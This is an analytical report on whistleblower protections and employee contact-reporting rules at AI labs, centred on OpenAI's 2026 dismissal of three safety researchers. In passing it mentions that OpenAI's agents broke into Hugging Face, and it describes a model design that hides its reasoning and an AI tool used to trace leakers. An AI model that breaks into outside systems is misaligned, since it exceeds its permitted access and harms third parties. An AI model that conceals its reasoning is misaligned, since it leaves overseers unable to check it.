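*Tides v. Boeing* (2011) shows that employees who go to the press can lack protection even when whistleblower law covers the subject of their report. Two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal controls, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was written to improve. Boeing, which required staff to get approval before releasing information to the media, dismissed both men. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that section 806 of the act protected reports only to the recipients it names. The auditors argued that a newspaper story might lead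 Congress or an agency to act, but the court rejected that argument.

Federal civil servants have more freedom to talk to reporters than private employees do. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. Private employees have no comparable defence, and their employers can make almost anything confidential by contract.

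Shield laws protect a reporter from having to name a source, but they don't stop a lab from asking its own engineer whether she was the source. Federal labour law protects most non-supervisory employees who talk to the press about their pay and working conditions, so a rule that makes them report every media contact is open to challenge.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects public disclosure under conditions that OpenAI's EU appendix summarises. An employee can go public at once if she reasonably fears an imminent public danger, retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Otherwise she must first report to a competent authority, and can go public only if it takes no appropriate action within the deadline, which is normally three months but which the authority can extend to six.

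OpenAI describes that second route too generously in the appendix. The wording "internally and/or to a competent authority" suggests that an unanswered internal report is enough. An internal report alone is not enough under the directive, unless the employee's country has adopted a more generous rule. An employee who relied on the appendix and called a newspaper after three months of silence from Compliance could have no protection.

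The directive's preamble treats elected officials and civil society organisations like the media. A researcher in Dublin who takes a concern to a member of parliament may therefore have to meet the conditions for public disclosure, while a colleague in California who works for a federal contractor could go straight to Congress. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from August 2026. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders or attempts to hinder reporting. A duty to tell the employer about each contact seems to hinder reporting rather than prevent it.

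British law matters here because Google DeepMind is based in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures made to get legal advice, and ministers have designated members of the House of Commons as recipients. An employee can go to a journalist or a safety group if she meets conditions much like the directive's and doing so is reasonable in all the circumstances. The disclosure can be about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken.

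### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Of these outside contacts, lab researchers are most likely to deal with safety groups in their ordinary work, but American whistleblower law barely mentions such groups. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, shows the possible consequences.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's first report of the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI did not name the three researchers at first. In a statement quoted by thezvi, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

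The fullest account is a later Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. They wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The security officers found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete automatically, and OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

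Two of the three had work reasons for talking to him. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to help METR, which tests AI models, investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal. He says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".

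Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal to that effect, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026).

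Wang's case looks different. In an X post quoted by Financial Express, she said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email inbox. The company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. But an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unexplained.

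The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied engaging with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and denied being the source of The Information's article, as Geo News (2026) also reported. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. In the text reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not describe that breach. They said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the sole reason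 for the dismissals.

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation and that Signal played some part in it. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has published no evidence against the researchers, and they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

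OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious, because it was looking for a leak about one of its most closely guarded secrets and some of the messages it wanted to check no longer existed. Korbak responds that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Whichever side is right about the practice, that doesn't settle whether he or his colleagues revealed anything.

Nobody has shown that any of the dismissals was based on a contact-reporting rule. Korbak's account suggests a rule about which channels staff may use. Balesni's suggests a practice of authorising some outside conversations, which is closer to a consent clause than to a reporting rule. OpenAI refers only to rules about information. It already knew that Korbak was in contact with METR, because it had given him that job. He might have failed to report a particular exchange, but nobody has said so publicly.

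### Whether the law protected those contacts

Even if everything the researchers say is true, the law may have given their outside conversations little protection. METR and Redwood are private organisations, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists such groups as recipients of protected disclosures. The trade-secret immunity would not have covered a document sent to Greenblatt, because he is neither a lawyer nor an official.

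The researchers might have a stronger case if they relied on what they said inside the company. They had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to control, and Korbak had complained that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Both California statutes cover some internal reports, but a general argument that a research direction is reckless probably would not meet SB 53's threshold of danger or section 1102.5's requirement of a suspected violation.

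Twenty House Democrats took up the case in a letter dated 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they called the three dismissed employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. The lawmakers' description is not a legal finding, and an employee can act as most people would expect a whistleblower to act without being protected by any statute.

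### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024, and the official reason was again that he had shared information with outsiders. According to his own account, which appears in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo warning that the company was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against espionage, particularly by China. He gave the memo to the board after a major security incident, and he says human resources formally warned him for doing so.

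According to the same post, the leak OpenAI cited concerned a different document, a brainstorming memo that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was being dismissed rather than just warned. If he is right, the outside contact was the official reason for his dismissal, and an internal report about spying made the punishment worse. This is only his account, and OpenAI might describe it differently.

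Aschenbrenner's case resembles the 2026 case only in part. He says he learned exactly which act he was fired for, while Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they have had no adequate explanation. There is no evidence in either case of a duty to report contacts. Both cases show that a lab can use a confidentiality rule to punish an exchange with outside researchers, so an exemption clause that covers only the contact-reporting rule would not protect employees from such punishment.

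### Evaluators who must tell the lab

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work from inside the company. The arrangement works much like a contact-reporting rule, except that the reporting duty falls on the outsiders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

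OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose the engineer is not on the list and wants to tell an assessor about her false test results. She has no form to fill in, but OpenAI still learns that she has something to say before the assessor hears it, just as it would under an advance-notice rule. The assessor may not keep her approach confidential.

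OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that common standards for such work do not yet exist. Apollo has some freedom to disclose the limits of its work. thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can publish the refusal. Disclosing a refusal helps readers judge the assessment but does not protect the employee who spoke.

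OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some control, since assessors with access to unreleased models could leak a great deal. Anthropic instead limited which subjects could be discussed, in an agreement with METR that it announced in October. Hindustan Times reported that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" and that Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. An employee can follow a limit on subjects without telling anyone whom she has met, but the limit depends on her judging the categories correctly.

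Whistleblower law gives little help with either arrangement. Section 806 protects a report to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An embedded assessor at a public company might meet that description, but one hired to test models for deception probably has no authority to investigate fraud or false statements. The engineer would be safer taking her results to an agency, or to a lawyer first.

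### Protection by recipient

The last column does not account for other laws that may cover the contact. Rule 21F-17 and the state laws on agencies apply separately, and a single conversation can fall under more than one of them.

| Recipient | What protects the contact | May the employer demand a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Section 806 for fraud, mainly at public companies; the contractor statutes at labs with federal contracts | No express ban, but punishing an employee for not reporting a protected contact would probably be retaliation |
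| State legislator | Section 740 in New York; in California, probably testimony to an inquiry, with private contacts uncertain | Risky in New York; unsettled in California, where section 1101 on political activity may forbid it |
| Lawyer | Privilege for the advice; immunity from trade-secret claims when reporting a suspected violation | Not for the content; a demand for the name and date is legally doubtful and would expose anonymous SEC tips |
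| Journalist, in the US | No general protection, apart from talk about working conditions | Usually yes, if the rule leaves out talk about working conditions |
| Outside safety group, in the US | No general protection | Usually yes, with the same exception |
| Journalist or safety group, in the EU | The Whistleblower Directive, if the employee meets its conditions for public disclosure | Not safely once she meets them, and the employer will seldom know whether she has |

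## How contact reports can reveal who spoke to an outsider

A lab that keeps a log of its employees' outside contacts can learn who spoke to a regulator without asking anyone. The employee's own entry or a colleague's may identify her. After a leak, the security team can compare the log with other records. If the log doesn't mention the contact, the lab can still dismiss her for not reporting it.

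### Entries by the employee and her colleagues

Suppose the engineer who knows about the false test results obeys the rule and reports that she spoke to a state regulator for twenty minutes on Tuesday. That entry directly reveals the contact. Other entries look harmless at first but become revealing later. Suppose she logs a dinner in March with a former colleague who now works for the regulator, and in June the regulator asks the lab for its original test results. A manager who wonders what prompted the request can search the log for anyone with a connection to the agency, and he will find the dinner whether or not she and her former colleague discussed the tests. The longer the lab keeps old entries, the further back he can search.

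A colleague can expose an engineer who spoke to an outsider just by reporting his own contacts honestly. For example, he might have a drink at a conference with her and a lawyer from the Attorney General's office, then write in his report that she stayed on with the lawyer after he left. A clause that exempts her from reporting a protected contact would not keep her name out of his report, because he does not know what she and the lawyer discussed. He may also report her directly, as OpenAI asks its staff to do when they suspect a media leak.

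### Matching the log with other records

Suppose the Attorney General's office writes to a lab and quotes from a confidential safety assessment. The lab's document system has a record of everyone who opened the assessment, and the security team can check which of them reported contact with an outsider in the weeks before the letter. Neither record identifies the source by itself, because many people may have read the assessment and plenty of employees meet outsiders for ordinary reasons, but together they can shorten the list of suspects considerably.

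A hypothetical calculation shows by how much. All the probabilities in it are invented. Forty people opened the assessment and one of them passed it on, so before anyone checks the log, each of them has a 2.5% chance of being the source. The source reports her contact with probability 0.5, in terms too vague to give her away. Each of the other 39 has logged some outside contact with probability 0.05. The chance that an employee with an entry is the source is then:

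0.5 / (0.5 + 39 × 0.05) = 0.5 / 2.45 ≈ 20%

Across a thousand leaks of this kind, 500 sources would have an entry in the log, and so would 1,950 of the 39,000 innocent readers (39 per leak). That means 500 of the 2,450 people with entries would be sources, or about one in five. If the team finds that only one of the forty readers has an entry, the probability that this person is the source rises to about 33%.

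Suppose that the rule exempts protected contacts, and that the source logs ordinary contacts at the same 5% rate as everyone else. The calculation becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 39 × 0.05), which is 2.5% again, so the team learns nothing from the log. The exemption protects the source only if the exempt contact leaves no trace. If the form had a box for "protected contact, details withheld", ticking it would probably be more revealing than a vague entry, because so few people other than the source would tick it.

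The log becomes more dangerous to the source when fewer people have seen the document:

| People who opened the document | Suspicion of each before checking the log | Someone with an entry | Someone without an entry | Someone with an entry, if protected contacts are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 20% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 12% | 20% |

A lab that takes security seriously will restrict its most sensitive documents to small groups, so the contact log is most revealing when someone discloses one of those documents. Exempting a contact from reporting keeps the log from adding to the suspicion, but an engineer who is one of five people with access is still one of five suspects.

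Narrowing the dates raises suspicion much as narrowing the group does. Suppose the team counts only entries from the week before the letter, and 1% of innocent readers have one. If the source still has a 50% chance of having an entry that week, the probability that an employee in the group of forty with such an entry is the source rises to about 56%.

Even at 20%, four out of five logged employees are innocent. A manager who quietly moved everyone with an entry off sensitive work would punish an average of about two innocent people per leak and would miss the source half the time.

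### Dismissal for keeping silent

Suppose instead that the engineer calls the Attorney General's office in March and leaves the call out of the log. In September a colleague mentions the call, and the lab dismisses her for failing to report an outside contact. The lab does not have to mention the Attorney General or the test results in the dismissal letter. If she sues, the lab will argue that it would have dismissed anyone who broke the rule.

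Her best evidence would be how the lab had treated other employees. If dozens of them had failed to log calls from recruiters and kept their jobs, the lab's explanation would be hard to believe. A rule that covers every outsider makes selective enforcement easy, because most employees will eventually break it.

A company's promise not to retaliate may not protect the employee either. OpenAI, for example, defines retaliation as adverse action taken "because you exercised your rights under this policy" or intended to discourage people from raising concerns. An employee dismissed under a separate security rule would have to show that the rule was not the real reason.

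Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that statutes presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected activity, as California's SB 497 does. The presumption would help an engineer who made a protected call in March and was dismissed in April, but not one whose lab discovered the call in September and punished her then. They also recommend protecting anyone the employer believes is a whistleblower, which section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already does in part.

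OpenAI said it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni for mishandling sensitive information, a description that could cover anything from selling model weights to discussing a research proposal on the wrong app. An outsider could find a dismissal under a contact-reporting rule just as hard to assess.

### HomeStreet's search for a whistleblower

The SEC has penalised a company for trying to find out who had spoken to the agency. Employees of HomeStreet, a Seattle financial company, had told management about errors in its accounting for interest-rate hedges. HomeStreet concluded that the accounting adjustments were wrong and disclosed the problem in a public filing in November 2014. In April 2015 the SEC asked the company for related documents. According to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), HomeStreet presumed that a whistleblower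 had prompted the request and began trying to identify the person.

HomeStreet suspected a former executive, whose lawyer had billed the company for representing him in the investigation. Someone suggested to the executive that the company might be able to refuse to pay under its agreement to cover his legal costs. *SEC Settles Another Action Involving Whistleblowers*, SEC Actions' summary of the order, adds that he had repeatedly told HomeStreet before he left that he was not a whistleblower. The company still asked his lawyer several times whether he was one. The lawyer refused to answer, at one point citing Rule 21F-17, and HomeStreet eventually paid the bill.

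HomeStreet may have been looking for a whistleblower who did not exist, since the SEC could have learned of the errors from the company's own filing. The SEC still found that the search broke Rule 21F-17. HomeStreet paid $500,000 without admitting or denying the findings. That sum also covered the accounting charges and the severance agreements that made former employees give up whistleblower awards, so it does not show what the search alone would have cost.

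HomeStreet had to ask people, and its questions became evidence against it. A lab with a contact log could try to identify who spoke to an outsider without asking anyone. The employee might never learn of the search, and a regulator would have trouble proving it took place unless the lab also recorded who had consulted the log.

### Barclays and Jes Staley

In June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter about a senior employee the bank had recently hired. The writer signed himself John Q. Public and claimed to be a shareholder. He questioned how Barclays had recruited the man and how its chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about him at a previous employer. Three days later, a second letter with similar allegations, apparently from a group of employees, reached a Barclays office in New York.

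Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, later fined Staley for trying to identify who wrote the first letter. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), he told the bank's security department on 28 June to find the writer. Senior colleagues advised against it the next day, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley wrongly took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing. Three days later he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search.

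The department's contacts in the United States found out when and where someone had bought the postage for the letter, and how much it had cost. The department then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and it never identified the writer.

The time and place of a purchase can identify the buyer only if investigators have a list of people to check them against. A log of employees' travel and outside meetings, such as a contact-reporting rule produces, would have been an obvious place to look. Barclays' security department investigated internal and external threats, much like the team that would probably hold such a log at a lab. The department resumed its work when the chief executive told it he had clearance, although the compliance department had not given him any.

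Staley also believed that he was not pursuing a whistleblower, because he thought the first writer was an outsider with a grudge and the bank's whistleblowing policy covered only employees. He did not pursue the second letter because it seemed to come from staff. But the PRA pointed out that the same people might have written both, so finding the first writer could have led him to the second. The bank's whistleblowing team treated internal and external reports alike, partly because it was hard to tell where an anonymous one came from. A security officer using a contact log to find a spy would have the same difficulty, and might learn that the suspect was a whistleblower only after identifying her.

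The PRA fined Staley £321,230 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. It set the fine at a tenth of his annual income, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, fined him a further £321,200 in its *Final Notice* (2018). Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

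The PRA placed Staley's conduct at the lower end of the scale for a breach of this kind, but thought he would have greatly damaged the bank's whistleblowing culture if he had succeeded. The regulators also required Barclays to tell them every year about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. According to the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, this requirement lasted until the end of 2020.

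The New York State Department of Financial Services fined the bank itself $15 million later in 2018 and gave a harsher account of the search. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, described how Barclays got help from a US postal inspector by telling him that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved possible crime, when it concerned the hiring of an executive. Barclays had also exempted its most senior managers and its board from annual whistleblowing training. The BBC reported New York's finding that Staley had pursued the writers of both letters, but the PRA found that he had tried to identify only the writer of the first.

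### Leak investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly has a tool that automates much of the matching. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information, the security team gives the tool the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The tool can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds the files or channels that contain the published information, lists who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

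The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. There is also no sign that the tool searches contact reports. If a lab added them, the tool could produce in minutes the shortlist that Barclays' security department spent weeks trying to get. It could also list several innocent people who happened to have access and an outside contact, as the calculation suggests.

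In its inquiry into the Astra leak, OpenAI asked to see employees' Signal chats. A search of private messages can easily uncover contacts unrelated to the leak. If one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had also been writing to a regulator on Signal, the security team might have seen those messages too.

### The employer's case for searching its records

A lab is generally entitled to investigate a leak. It owns its documents and runs the systems that hold them, and it may lose a valuable trade secret if it does nothing. The threat is real. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* noted that the dismissals came a few weeks after a Saudi national was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

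Barclays' policy made an exception that let the bank try to identify an anonymous writer if its whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious. The PRA did not object to this exception, but it did object that Staley, whom the letter criticised, had directed the search himself without properly consulting the people responsible for whistleblowing. A lab could reasonably conclude that it may look for a leaker as long as someone without a personal interest decides when and how to search, and limits who can see the log.

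Contact records can also help innocent employees. Suppose a reporter writes to a researcher, who declines to talk and tells the security team the same day. If the reporter publishes a leaked document a month later, the researcher has a dated record that she disclosed the contact before anyone suspected her. Without it, the security team might find the reporter's message in her inbox and assume she leaked the document.

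The absence of a log entry is much weaker evidence of innocence. In the hypothetical group of forty, it lowers the probability that an employee is the source from 2.5% to 1.3%, because half of all sources would not have reported their contact. Access records can be much stronger evidence. If they reliably show that she never opened the document or saw a copy, she is no longer one of the forty, and the lab can establish that without knowing whom anyone has spoken to.

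## Whether reporting duties deter employees from speaking

The studies that come closest to measuring whether a contact-reporting rule deters whistleblowers all measure something else, such as the effect of non-disclosure agreements or of the cost of losing a job. A simple model shows how they bear on the question. Suppose an employee weighs the good she expects a disclosure to do against what it might cost her:

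expected cost = chance the employer finds out × chance it then retaliates × what she would lose

A contact-reporting rule makes an employer more likely to find out that an employee has spoken to a regulator. To use invented numbers, suppose the engineer who knows about the false test results thinks there is a 20% chance that her lab will learn of her call to a regulator, and a 30% chance that it would then dismiss her, which would cost her $1 million. Her expected cost is $60,000. If the lab requires her to report the call and she does, the lab is certain to find out, and her expected cost rises to $300,000. If she doesn't report it, the lab is less likely to find out, but has another reason to dismiss her if it does.

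Most of the research concerns what an employee would lose by speaking up or how likely retaliation is. If people speak up more when either falls, they will presumably speak up less when a reporting duty makes discovery more likely. This inference leaves out the possibility that employees also learn about their rights from the duty.

### Agreements that require notice

The best evidence on a duty to report contacts comes from officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that non-disclosure agreements sometimes require signatories to inform the company under investigation of any contact with law enforcement (GAO, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026).

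Some people bound by non-disclosure agreements refused to cooperate with the FTC or limited what they told it. Others answered its questions only after notifying the company. The officials explained that this notice lets the company prepare its answers and shape testimony. A notice clause can therefore damage an investigation even if everyone bound by it still talks to investigators.

The officials gave no figures, and they did not distinguish people who feared having to give notice from those who thought the agreement barred them from talking at all. They could also describe only people the FTC had dealt with, so they would not have known about anyone who never called because of a notice clause.

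GAO also interviewed six organisations chosen for their experience of whistleblowing, including Whistleblower Aid and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Most said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can discourage disclosures. Specialists explained that even an unenforceable agreement may have this effect, because the employee doesn't know it is unenforceable. GAO reported these opinions and did not measure the effect, but they suggest that a lab's contact-reporting rule could deter staff even if it breaks Rule 21F-17.

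Two of the specialists named lawyers' fees as a deterrent. Highly paid researchers can more easily afford to ask a lawyer whether a rule is valid, so they might be harder to mislead. Legal advice helps them less if the same rule requires them to report the conversation with the lawyer.

### What workers disclosed after states limited the agreements

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied three states that barred employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's narrower law in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. They examined workers' anonymous reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers.

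The states also adopted other measures against harassment at about the same time, so simply comparing reviews before and after the laws would have been misleading. The economists therefore used differences between industries. Non-disclosure agreements cover about 41% of workers in construction but 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If the agreements had been suppressing criticism, ratings in the three states should have fallen further after the laws in the industries that used them most, compared with the same industries elsewhere.

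In the main estimate, based on about 3.65 million reviews, moving from an industry where nobody has an agreement to one where everybody does lowered the rating by 0.27 stars out of five. In an average industry, where about 60% of workers have an agreement, the rating fell by 0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16 stars, or roughly 5% of the average rating. Workers also wrote about 8% more in the section for drawbacks, and mentions of harassment rose by 22%.

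Reviewers who gave low ratings became about 23% less likely to hide their job titles. Sockin and colleagues think this is because they were less afraid of retaliation. The result is relevant to contact reports because it concerns people's willingness to reveal who they are. But the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation for workers who spoke out, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that and how much from weaker agreements.

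The evidence on complaints to government agencies is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%, but the data did not distinguish industries, so the economists could not separate the effect of the agreements from that of the other harassment laws. Workplace safety inspections prompted by complaints rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Workers also had new reasons to complain because of the pandemic.

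The economists later published a revised version of the paper, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), and the main results barely changed. Ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

Employees may also have talked more to the press after states weakened non-disclosure agreements that covered misconduct. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that business news about companies increased and became more negative after these changes. The increase was concentrated among companies that had large workforces and already received a lot of coverage. The researchers observed the articles but not the reporters' sources, so they had to infer that employees were talking more.

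These percentages may not hold at a frontier lab. An anonymous reviewer at a company with thousands of staff can complain about a bullying manager with little risk of being identified. A researcher describing the failure of an unreleased model may be one of five people who know about it. Her concern may also involve trade secrets, which the state laws left employers free to protect. The studies still support the general claim that people say less when their employer's paperwork makes speaking seem dangerous.

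### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) examined large increases in unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a worker's pay after she loses her job. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Recorded violations and penalties also increased, which suggests that many of the additional complaints had merit.

As the model predicts, the effect was concentrated in companies where weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring suggested that retaliation was more likely. Someone who thinks her employer would never dismiss her for speaking has little reason to care how much she would lose if dismissed, or how likely she is to be discovered. A contact-reporting rule would therefore probably deter employees from speaking most strongly at a lab whose staff already expect retaliation.

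Unemployment benefits would replace only a small fraction of a frontier researcher's pay, so she has more reason to think about her equity. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI, and an employee who is dismissed usually loses any unvested shares. If the company is private, she may also be unable to sell her vested shares, so much of her wealth depends on the employer she is thinking of reporting.

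She might also stay quiet to protect the value of her shares, even if she doesn't fear retaliation. If her disclosure damages the company, the shares lose value whether or not anyone discovers that she was the source. An exemption clause would not change that. A lab that measured only how many people spoke up could blame the reporting rule for silence that the shares had caused.

Some AI researchers have large savings and offers from competitors, so they could cope with being fired more easily than a warehouse worker could. But one specialist told GAO that some whistleblowers fear being shut out of their whole field more than they fear retaliation from their own employer. This fear might be especially strong among staff at frontier labs because only a few companies build frontier models. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's work gives reason to expect that some lab employees would be deterred, but it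 doesn't show how many.

### Protecting whistleblowers in a laboratory

In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) could observe how much misconduct goes unreported, which is normally hidden in real companies. They recruited 648 people, almost all students at the University of Hamburg. Of these, 240 took part in the main comparison.

In each of 30 rounds, one participant played an employer who could earn extra money by harming a third party. Another played an employee, who decided in advance whether to report the employer if he misbehaved and whether to report him if he did not. A participant playing a prosecutor saw any report and decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then replace the employee with an outsider. He normally gained from replacing a less productive employee and lost from replacing a more productive one. In the version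 with protection, he could not dismiss an employee who had reported him, even falsely.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| More productive employee reports real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employee reports real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employee makes a false report | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employee makes a false report | 23% | 81% |
| Prosecutor investigates after a report | 93% | 65% |

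Protection clearly increased honest reporting. Without it, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who had reported them, although doing so cost the employers money. They dismissed only 1% of the more productive employees who had stayed silent.

But false reports increased too, so a report became weaker evidence of misconduct. Without protection, a report was about 3.8 times as likely when the employer had misbehaved as when he had not, averaged across the two types of employee. With protection, that ratio fell to about 1.6. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports. Employers did not misbehave less, and when paired with more productive employees they misbehaved more often, 56% of the time compared with 42%.

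The false reports in the experiment would be a poor argument against exempting protected contacts from a lab's reporting rule. Less productive employees made them because any report saved them from dismissal. An exemption would only let an employee keep a conversation to herself, so she would gain nothing by inventing a complaint to qualify for it.

The employer learned of every report in both versions of the experiment, much as a lab would if all its staff obeyed a contact-reporting rule. The results therefore offer some support for the view that strong enough protection can make up for the loss of secrecy. But the employer in the experiment could not dismiss a protected employee at all, whereas a real employee usually has to sue after her dismissal and might wait years for a result. The stakes were also much lower than in a real job, since a dismissed employee lost 40 points, worth about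 €2.67 if the experimenters selected that round for payment.

### Fear of being identified

In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal, surveyed about 42,000 federal employees. Among those who believed that someone had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing, about a third said they had experienced threats or acts of reprisal, roughly the same share as in 1992.

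These people had already reported something, so the figure does not show how many others kept quiet for fear of exposure. The same survey suggested that most employees gave more weight to whether a report might save lives and whether their agency would act on it than to what might happen to them. If lab researchers think the same way, a contact-reporting rule may deter them less from reporting a catastrophic danger than from reporting a misleading statement to investors.

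Civil servants are hard to dismiss and hold no shares in their employer, so neither result gives an estimate for a frontier lab. The evidence of fear at labs is mostly anecdotal. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 complained of a culture that discouraged speaking up. Four people are too few to show how most staff feel, and people who have just lost their jobs may view the company more negatively than the colleagues who remain.

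### Whether a clear exemption could encourage reports

A lab could argue that a well-written contact-reporting rule would increase disclosures. At a lab without one, an engineer may have read only her confidentiality agreement and assumed that she cannot talk to anyone. If the lab adopts a rule that opens with a clear exemption, she learns in her annual security training that she may call a regulator without telling the company.

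Some evidence supports this argument. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that regulators will investigate their tips. Specialists at one organisation told GAO that training on retaliation may increase reports because staff learn how to make them. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for news coverage of non-disclosure agreements, the estimated effects of the state laws shrank by roughly a fifth to a quarter. This suggests that people spoke more freely partly because they had heard about the issue.

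But an exemption inside a security rule differs from general publicity because employees read it alongside a reminder that the company wants to know whom they meet. They may believe the reminder more readily than the exemption, especially if the security team delivers both.

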